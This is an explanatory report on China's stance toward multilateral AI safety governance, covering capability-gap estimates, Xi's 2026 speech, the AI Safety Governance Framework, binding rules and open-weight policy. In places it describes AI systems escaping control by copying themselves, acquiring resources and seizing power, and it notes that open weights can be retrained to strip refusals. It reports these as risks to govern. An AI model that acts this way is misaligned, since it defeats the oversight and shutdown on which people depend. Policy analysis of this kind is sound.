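# China and multilateral AI safety governance

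## What the question means and where China stands in AI

Multilateral AI safety governance means arrangements among several states to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These range from scientific reports that governments commission together to treaties that would limit what developers may build. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so much of the discussion is about whether China's government would join such an arrangement, on what terms, and whether anyone could tell if it complied.

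### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in early 2025 is ordinary at the end of 2026.

Every such model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output. A company that sells a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to it. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with the right hardware can then download it, run it and change it, and nobody can recall it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones, which also come with their code and training data, and notes that most models described as open are only open-weight.

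Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. They often count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Luong, the largest American training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The American run was about 33 times as large.

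Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen if a system copied itself beyond its operators' reach. It could also happen less dramatically, if an institution handed over so many decisions to software that nobody dared switch it off.

### One word for safety and security

Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as Webster (2026) notes in passing in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* This matters a good deal for diplomacy, because a Chinese official who calls for "AI safety" may mean keeping chatbots off forbidden political topics, protecting the power grid from hackers, or preventing the runaway systems that worry safety researchers in London and San Francisco. Often the phrase covers all three.

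In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Many people in the international AI safety community took note of that last line. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, accepts a caution from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that "control" in Chinese official usage has meanings beyond an AI system going rogue. Webster adds that the disasters safety researchers fear would certainly be among the things Xi wants to avoid. The speech is therefore decent evidence that China's leaders worry about runaway AI, but little can be inferred from it about how high that worry ranks among their others.

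The official idea of security is also wider than either English word. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes it as tied to sovereignty and economic development. Western safety researchers usually count the release of powerful weights as a risk, but a Chinese planner can count it as a gain in *anquan*, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline, on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access.

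A negotiator learns almost nothing from the term "AI safety" unless the speaker names the hazard. A Chinese proposal about engineered pathogens or systems that resist shutdown overlaps with what other governments fear, but one about harmful information may overlap very little.

### Four levels of taking part

"Joining" international governance can mean very different things, and arguments about China often go wrong because one side has summits in mind and the other has inspections. It helps to separate four levels:

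1. Talking: governments attend summits, hold bilateral meetings and sign statements that bind nobody.
2. Sharing information: they warn each other of serious incidents, or exchange test results and research on safeguards.
3. Following common standards: developers in each country run the same tests or apply the same safeguards, and each government polices its own companies.
4. Accepting binding limits that others can check: a government promises, for example, to allow no training run above a certain size, and gives outsiders some means of confirming it.

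Cooperation on AI safety gets harder as it moves from talks to binding limits. Talks demand little of governments. Sharing information can expose a country's weaknesses, so it is easiest between allies. Britain and the United States already do it. Their testing institutes jointly examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its developer had published the weights. Common standards constrain companies that would rather release their models early. Binding limits with checks require a government to let rivals inspect some of its most sensitive industry, which governments of every kind dislike.

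China already takes part in international talks on AI, so the question is how far beyond talking it will go. In July 2026 it gathered 29 founding members in Shanghai for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, as Cheung and Wang report. In September it agreed with the United States to hold government talks on AI. The two governments also agreed on a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which would move them from talking to sharing information if both use it in earnest.

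### How far behind China is

Two widely circulated estimates of China's position in AI appear to conflict. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Cheung and Wang report a much more pessimistic estimate from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose low-cost reasoning model startled investors in January 2025. They say Liang told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of US compute and is therefore two years behind.

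The six-month figure has decent support. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The most capable model was American throughout that period.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got eight months when it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

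pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly matches a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI fits the abilities that best explain the scores on 16 benchmarks, then compares the Chinese and American trends over time. On the resulting scale an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 got about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so the American model had roughly twelve times the odds. The Chinese model performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before.

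DeepSeek's own published results made the same model look only two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite working programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so no developer could have trained on it.

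Some reports express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's annual AI Index, put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state press, put it at around 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record. Neither figure can be converted into months. When two models both score near the top of a test, the last few points may take a long time to gain, so a small difference in score is compatible with the lag that CAISI measured.

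A single number also leaves out differences between fields. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, beat every rival on a leaderboard for building web pages. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored significantly below the newest American models on hacking tasks, which matter more for safety.

Liang's estimate is less well sourced. It comes from minutes or a transcript that spread online in July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when Zhang reported on it for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it either. But their sources said that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly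 because the reports annoyed Liang, which suggests that he said something similar to investors.

The accounts also disagree on the numbers. Zhang reads DeepSeek as saying that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had needed one-twentieth of their computing power for comparable results. That one-twentieth describes one firm's efficiency, while Cheung and Wang's five percent describes a whole country. A founder raising money for chips also has a strong incentive to emphasize the chip shortage.

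Still, China is short of computing power. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang reportedly said the company could not afford to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

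### Why the two estimates differ

The six-month figure applies to finished products, while Liang's applies to the resources for making the next ones. Chinese developers have learned to get more out of each chip, so their models are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their hardware. Neither Cheung and Wang nor Zhang gives a formula for converting a twentieth of the compute into a two-year lag, and the two-year figure is best read as an experienced insider's guess.

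*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's essay from the week of Kimi K3's announcement, separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward gap is how long ago the Americans had a model as good as Kimi K3, which was about five months. The forward gap is how long China will take to match the best American model. The essay's central estimates for this were nine to 11 months, counting from the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forward gap is longer because the American trend is steeper. Its estimate is also more speculative, since it assumes that both trends continue.

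Most public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from late February, about six weeks before its launch. Comparisons of released models therefore tend to understate the American lead, and estimates that include the models American laboratories are now training will be larger.

Part of China's AI capability may come from American models. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on them, although *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that analysts see other explanations, such as efficiency. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into homegrown and US-derived parts, and asks what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. If the US-derived part is large,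 Chinese progress would slow too, and the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause than the six-month figure implies. The paper calls the influence of such copying plausibly significant, but this is not a measurement.

The two estimates suit different purposes. Six months, or perhaps a little more, is the better starting point for judging what a Chinese model could do today if misused. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months. The compute shortage matters more for a treaty. A cap on training runs that immediately constrained American companies might not constrain Chinese ones for some time, and Beijing could fear that it would lock in the American lead.

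China's position in AI depends on many developers, not on DeepSeek alone. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a rotating group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The leading Chinese model changes quickly. DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by April 2026. CAISI (2026) then judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. By mid-July, Kimi K3 had overtaken both. The users of Chinese models are not mainly in China. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, and Luong counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

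A safety agreement without China would leave out developers who could plausibly match, within about a year, a model that American companies had judged too dangerous to release. If one of those developers published the model's weights, every country that had signed would be exposed to the danger, and no later agreement could retrieve the copies already downloaded.

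## What the Chinese government says and does about AI risk

Whether Beijing would want a safety agreement depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Outsiders can only infer this from speeches, plans and rules. Speeches are the weakest evidence because they take little effort. Plans and technical guidelines are stronger because officials spend time on them, but companies can legally ignore them. Rules with penalties are the strongest evidence because officials have to enforce them and companies have to pay for compliance or fines.

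Chinese government speeches and guidelines mention AI catastrophe fairly often. The rules that regulators enforce are stronger evidence of the government's priorities, and they mostly cover what AI systems may publish and how companies must label it.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) made four "observations". First, he said countries should be open, encourage open source and use AI throughout their industries. Second, they should be alert to risk and keep AI "secure and controllable". Third, they should prevent AI from reducing the variety of the world's civilizations. Fourth, they should write global rules together, respect the role of the United Nations and help poorer countries catch up.

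Xi addressed the dangers of AI in his view on security, where he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same passage, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) interprets this as a dig at the United States.

Much of this wording is old. Sheehan believes the phrase about human control first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry. It reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023. The closing call to "forestall loss of control" is newer. In DigiChina's expert forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specifically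 of AI. Xi had raised the danger in January 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, but he was discussing future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only as a formality.

Sheehan is cautious about the word "control" because of its history in Chinese policy. In the 2010s Chinese officials used "controllable" loosely to mean state control over AI technology. From the early 2020s some documents also used it to mean humanity's control over AI, and the term now also appears in discussions of malfunctioning industrial systems. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI. It describes loss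 of control as either a thing no longer working according to rules or human wishes, or people losing the ability to operate and manage it. That description covers both a chemical plant with faulty control software and a model that copies itself onto foreign servers.

This ambiguity affects some of Xi's phrases more than others. Sheehan calls "always under human control" the standard, explicit way to refer to human control over AI on the largest scale. The closing line is vaguer. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, puts it first in a collection of Chinese statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. That reading is reasonable, but the phrase alone doesn't establish it.

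### Plans and Party documents

The Party was planning for AI safety well before the speech. In July 2024 its Central Committee resolved at the Third Plenum to create a system of AI safety oversight. This appears in a passage of the resolution on public safety, alongside food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems he later requested in Shanghai.

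Officials almost never mention the risks without the opportunities. On a visit to Shanghai that same month, Xi called for stronger policy support, more trained people and more "safe and reliable" AI products, according to a speech by Premier Li Qiang that Geopolitechs (2025) summarises. Webster traces the pairing to 2014, when Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis. This formula does not indicate what officials will do when the two conflict.

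On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, said that the government would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin's report on the announcement, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press reports, adds that officials are also preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Some coverage describes the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts anywhere to prevent AI from escaping human control. But the reports give no timetable, and it is much too early to judge the plan by its description.

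### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, guided its development. Two bodies under the CAC published it: TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities and laboratories among the contributors to the second version.

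TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The table compares them on loss of control and weapons. Its entries for version 2.0 come from Sheehan and Singer, Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), and *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

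| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| How AI might escape control | It acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control | The same steps, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Principles | None of the four concerns loss of control | A new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Keeping control | Clearer explanations of how AI systems work, among general technical measures | Humans make the final decision at critical stages; circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
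| Weapons | AI lowers the skill that a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Training data may contain weapons knowledge, and tools that look up documents could help terrorists use it |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious |

The description of a rogue system hardly changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Version 1.0 already included the risk of AI copying itself and trying to take power from humans, though it listed this last in a group of ethical risks that began with discrimination. The larger change is that version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle and attached a few engineering measures. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website that Jiang quotes, called the new approach a "major leap", which seems generous. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded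 AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* more aptly compares the change to turning a declaration into an instruction manual.

The weapons provisions also changed less than the commentary suggests. Sheehan and Singer quote version 2.0 on keeping sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training sets, but version 1.0 had the same measure in almost the same words. Version 1.0 also told developers to trace who was using their systems so that nobody could build such weapons with them.

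The Framework covers safety in the broad official sense of *anquan*. Version 1.0 counts foreign export restrictions as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It also covers "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare". Version 2.0 lists nearly 30 risks, including lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and, for the first time, the dangers of open-weight models. Neither version ranks the risks by importance, so readers can find support in the Framework for the view that officials fear runaway AI or that they are concerned with censorship.

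Still, the Framework has had consequences. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third version followed in September 2026 and extends to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

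### The rules that bind

China's binding rules for generative AI date from 2023, when the government issued interim measures for companies that provide it. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the researcher Kristy Loke describes the result as a system of disclosure before and after launch that focuses on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output.

The most prominent change since then is an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which the standing committee of China's legislature passed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) explains that China is adding AI provisions to existing laws because it has no single AI law. According to the translation in Haynes Boone's *Strictest amendment to China's cyber security law in effect*, the new Article 20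 says that the state "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision". The same sentence commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and the construction of computing power. The article places duties only on the state, so a developer cannot violate it. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amendment raised fines, but for violations of cybersecurity obligations.

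Labelling rules affect companies more directly, by requiring them to mark AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to these requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. Mills reports that the CAC penalised several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Labels help against fraud and fake news, but they would not stop a model from assisting a terrorist.

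China's courts have begun to address autonomous AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on who is liable when AI causes harm. For generative AI that exists only as software, the victim must show that the provider was at fault. The court's official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care the more autonomous a system is. A stricter standard applies to robots. Liability gives companies a financial reason to test their agents, although lawsuits are poorly suited to a disaster that bankrupts the defendant or kills the people who would sue.

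Device makers may also have to give any device with a built-in AI agent an identity code before it can connect to the network, according to an industry ministry notice reported in the news site Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026). The code would help investigators trace a malfunctioning agent and help the police trace its owner.

Sheehan cautions against assuming that the "emergency response" Xi requested in Shanghai means preparation for a runaway system. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. The legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026 in a package of changes to 15 laws, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not connect that amendment with AI.

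None of these measures requires developers to show, before releasing a model, that it cannot help someone make a pathogen or that its operators can always shut it down. Lu calls China's current requirements for the underlying models modest.

### Who decides

The Politburo sets the direction and the legislature passes the laws, but regulators and ministries with their own aims supply most of the detail. Xi's speech was ambiguous enough to leave them plenty of room to pursue those aims. Sheehan expects officials and researchers to cite it in regulatory fights and grant applications, each for their own purposes.

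The CAC has the most power over AI products. It has mainly been interested in controlling online information, and it works closely with the Party. The office of the Party's cyberspace commission was one of the two principal drafters of the Cybersecurity Law amendment, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Geopolitechs notes that since issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding law and has instead kept its influence through the yearly Framework.

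The industry ministry cares about whether products work and whether companies can sell them. It is responsible for a state-led safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The commerce ministry controls exports. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on selling or releasing AI models abroad. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that the options included barring public release. FDD interprets the talks as a sign of growing worry about hacking. But the ministry also discussed harsher criminal penalties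 for "distilling" Chinese models (training a rival model on their answers), which would protect commercial secrets. Beijing has since announced draft controls.

The NDRC announced the push for an AI law, which is a little surprising because its job is to plan economic growth. It also wrote the plan for AI cooperation with developing countries that accompanied Xi's speech. A law that reflects its outlook would probably give as much space to data and computing power as to danger, and that is what the planned legislation will cover, according to AiSeek's digest. The science ministry's influence has been less visible. China got its phrase about keeping AI under human control from the ministry's expert advisers, but the ministry doesn't police AI companies.

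The foreign ministry wants influence abroad, especially among developing countries. It handles the international side of the World AI Conference, which the city of Shanghai runs. The CAC has had its own event, the World Internet Conference, since 2014, and Sheehan believes this rivalry affects how different ministries take part. Geopolitechs expected the CAC to keep to its domestic rules and let China's new international AI organisation represent the country abroad. If so, the diplomats who meet foreign governments will have little authority over Chinese models, and the CAC or the commerce ministry will have to carry out any promise they make.

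### Three explanations of official concern

Analysts explain Beijing's interest in AI safety in three main ways: its leaders fear a catastrophe, they chiefly want political control, or they want influence abroad. These motives probably coexist.

The evidence that the Chinese government really fears an AI catastrophe is stronger than sceptics allow, because much of it comes from documents written for a Chinese audience. The CAC launched version 2.0 of the Framework at a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly a week later would have been a far better place to reach a foreign audience. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the update brought existential risks into policy. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's leading theoretical journal printed an essay on keeping technology a tool of humans. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁,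 2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for the worst AI accident and argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. A student doesn't speak for the leadership, but the topic is evidently respectable at the school.

These are all statements rather than actions, however, and many come from advisers. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI system's goals match those of its makers) the way foreign safety researchers do. She reads the journal essay as an argument for preserving human judgment and power in general, a much broader subject than alignment.

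Sheehan and Singer say the core driver of China's binding AI regulation is control over politically sensitive content. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin in July 2026 that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that the misuse of AI for weapons got comparatively little attention. Graylin thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in Beijing, but his colleague Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking and saw official thinking beginning to change.

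The lack of binding rules against catastrophe is weaker evidence that the Chinese government is unconcerned than it may seem. Regulators everywhere tend to start with harms that have already happened, such as fake videos, rather than hypothetical ones such as rogue superintelligence. Lu adds that when Chinese models were well behind the leading ones, officials regarded the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. On this account, officials would extend the rules to the models themselves as Chinese models caught up.

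Concern about political control and fear of catastrophe also overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. A government that tolerates no rival centre of power therefore has its own strong reason to fear such a system. Foreign negotiators who want China's help with this danger don't need Chinese officials to share Western reasons for worrying about it.

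China's search for influence best explains the setting of Xi's speech. Chen, Hall and Baptista of Reuters described it as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI, and Jamestown Foundation's *Xi bids for global leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* describes the conference as part of a longer effort to promote China's approach abroad. Lu suggests more specifically that Chinese companies want foreign customers, and that a country with nearly the best models has to look responsible if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. But the search for influence abroad doesn't explain why TC260 would ask Chinese engineers to build circuit breakers, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly for domestic use.

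On present evidence, most of what China enforces is meant to maintain political control, and the wish for influence explains much of how Xi talks to foreigners. Technical advisers seem to really fear catastrophe, and Xi has expressed that concern in speeches, but it has not yet led to a heavy burden on any major company.

### What would settle it

Measures that slow China's growth would be the best evidence of how seriously the government takes AI risk. Beijing already accepts some economic drawbacks for the sake of political control. Graylin found that developers consider the existing rules burdensome. The government has been less willing to accept such drawbacks to protect against misuse. Webster points out that it could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but allowed all three.

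Compulsory tests before release would be a good sign, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more of them after Xi's speech. What the tests cover matters more than how many there are. Failing a company because its chatbot mentions the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would show only that censorship continues. But if a regulator delayed a politically harmless flagship model because it was too good at designing pathogens or resisted being shut down, fear of catastrophe would be by far the best explanation.

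Export limits will be harder to interpret because, as Arcesati notes, they could come from concern about alignment or from worry about leaking know-how. One way to distinguish the two is to see whether the limits also apply within China. Domestic limits would suggest that a ministry thinks the model itself is dangerous, since protecting trade secrets is no reason to stop Chinese companies from using it. Limits on hacking ability would be ambiguous even then, because a government may want to keep that ability for its own use.

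How China publicizes its safety measures is also evidence of its motives. If it mainly wanted influence abroad, it would announce them in English at international events and do little to enforce them afterwards. Less visible steps, such as giving safety researchers more computing power or giving inspectors authority to examine a model before its release, would be stronger evidence of concern about safety. Arcesati is watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

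The AI law that the NDRC has promised may provide an earlier test. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law imposed duties only on the state. If the new law required developers to test for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and penalised those who released a model that failed, it would be far better evidence than anything Xi said in Shanghai.

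## Why open-weight models divide Chinese policy

Open-weight models bring the Chinese government's two aims for AI, development and security, into conflict. Publishing a strong model spreads Chinese technology around the world at little expense to the state, but no ministry can control the model afterwards. In his Shanghai speech, Xi encouraged open source and also asked for AI that stays controllable, so supporters of either aim can quote him. Webster warns against reading Xi's encouragement of open source as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", comes from a 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing technology in general.

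### Why nobody can take published weights back

A company that keeps its model closed can respond to misuse by reading suspicious requests, blocking accounts, adding filters or switching the model off. A regulator who wants any of this done can contact the company.

Publishing the weights gives all of that up. A person who runs a copy offline leaves no record with the developer. They can also retrain it with far less computing power than the original training took, and people often do this to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. They can then publish the altered version under another name. The copies would still work even if the Chinese government persuaded the sharing platform Hugging Face to delete the original page. Gu Lingyun, of Beijing University's school of intelligence science, raised this worry at a legal roundtable in May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. A government's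 only real chance to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release.

The size of the largest models offers some protection against misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A senior engineer at Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which publishes its own models, told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights on this scale changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about lone criminals, but it is weaker for hostile states or gangs that can rent servers, and it will get weaker as hardware gets cheaper.

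### What Beijing gains

The most visible gain is adoption abroad. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules", in Cheung and Wang's translation.

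That is more of a hope than a finding. A foreign company can download Qwen, retrain it and ignore every Chinese norm, for the same reasons that nobody can recall it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the spread of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on whom for technology, but urges policymakers to study how people deploy the models. Download counts don't show that. Webster mentions softer benefits that are easier to believe in, including goodwill towards China, extra business for its cloud companies, and attention that helps a start-up find investors and staff.

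Open release also helps companies that are short of computing power. Developers around the world improve a published model on their own machines and can run it for customers. This matters to a start-up that lacks the chips to serve its users while it trains its next model. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, have sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run their models for customers.

Open-weight models also benefit Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips is awkward. When a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights, Huawei's engineers can tune their own chips and software to that model directly. In the unconfirmed remarks to investors that circulated in July, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said Chinese products were rapidly dismantling Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one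 from Nvidia.

The United States has had no good way to stop this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang found that it had not been replaced by August 2026, although people in Washington had begun to discuss banning open-weight models by country of origin.

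The security argument for open weights is that the state wants to run models offline, outside any supplier's control. A closed model from a Chinese supplier would keep data in the country and under the authority of Chinese regulators, but the supplier could still cut off access. Gu described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". However, this argument does not require public release, because a ministry could get the weights from Alibaba under a contract. The state could therefore meet its needs while keeping the strongest models in China, as some Chinese lawyers now propose.

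Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to publish or withhold model weights, so when one stops publishing, it may not be because Beijing ordered it. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers, so a Chinese company must be open to enter that market at all. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. At Alibaba, Chinese media described a dispute in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who wanted the revenue from paid access. Alibaba then kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, but returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

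### What officials fear

Chinese officials seem to worry most about hacking. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, cites two people who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work. The authorities feared that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, responded that China needs its own Mythos. Mythos is a closed American model, but if a Chinese laboratory built an equivalent and published its weights, criminals and hostile governments everywhere could use it on Chinese power stations.

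Some Chinese scholars also worry that open-weight models could help people make weapons. Huang Li, whose work has support from a major state research fund, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, shows that regulators were considering open release well before Mythos. It lists inherited flaws among the dangers of open-weight models. Developers build thousands of products on a few published models, so a flaw or hidden weakness in one can pass into everything derived from it, and the original developer has no way to send a fix.

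The last fear is of losing technology and companies to foreigners. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the government tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. According to Reuters, officials also investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export law.

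### The idea of tiers

Tiered governance is a proposal to regulate models by sensitivity. Developers would release basic models freely, submit stronger ones for review, and keep the most sensitive in China.

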